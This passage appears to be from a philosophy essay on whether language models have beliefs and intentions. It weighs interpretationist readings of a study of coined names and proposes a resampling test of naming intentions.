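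This is close to what interpretationists ask for, because the attributed belief predicts answers that the researchers did not use to infer it. But the questions all concern yes-or-no facts, and the study tests beliefs, not intentions. A bibliotechnist could also say that human writing about a single patient is consistent in the same way, and that capable models reproduce this consistency. Smolin and Wilder do not test that explanation, and they set aside whether interpretationism is true.

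For an interpretationist who finds all this convincing, coined names add little support for the general claim that models have attitudes. If she already gives that claim a probability of 0.95, becoming certain that a coined name refers would raise it only to 0.98, using the earlier values of 0.9 and 0.3. A model's consistent talk about Marion Starlight is also not wholly new evidence, because it draws on the same ability to keep track of things in a text that helped to persuade her.

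Interpretationists also judge a system by its behaviour as a whole. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes an agent, built around a language model, whose many conversations over a day gradually bring about a party. Little connects those conversations unless we attribute to the agent the goal of holding a party. A single riddle with an invented name is only a small part of such a pattern.

The published qualification therefore narrows the audience to mainly undecided interpretationists. Interpretationists who are already persuaded gain little, and people with a different theory of intentions learn nothing about intentions as they understand them. Without the qualification, the semantic argument is addressed to anyone who thinks that naming requires an intention, including people whom no amount of fluent behaviour would convince.

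A persuaded interpretationist could still use coined names to test whether models have the kind of intention that naming requires. A model might have beliefs about kidney disease without ever intending a name for anything. Smolin and Wilder's method suggests a test. A researcher could stop a model just after it has introduced an invented name and make many copies of the conversation. In each copy, she would ask one question, such as whether the person was a lawyer, died young or ever held office. She would then infer the name's bearer from half of the answers and try to predict the rest. If she could predict them well by assuming the name referred to one historical figure, attributing an intention about that figure would explain the model's behaviour. If the answers fitted no single person, the model would not yet have given anyone a name, though it might still have many beliefs.
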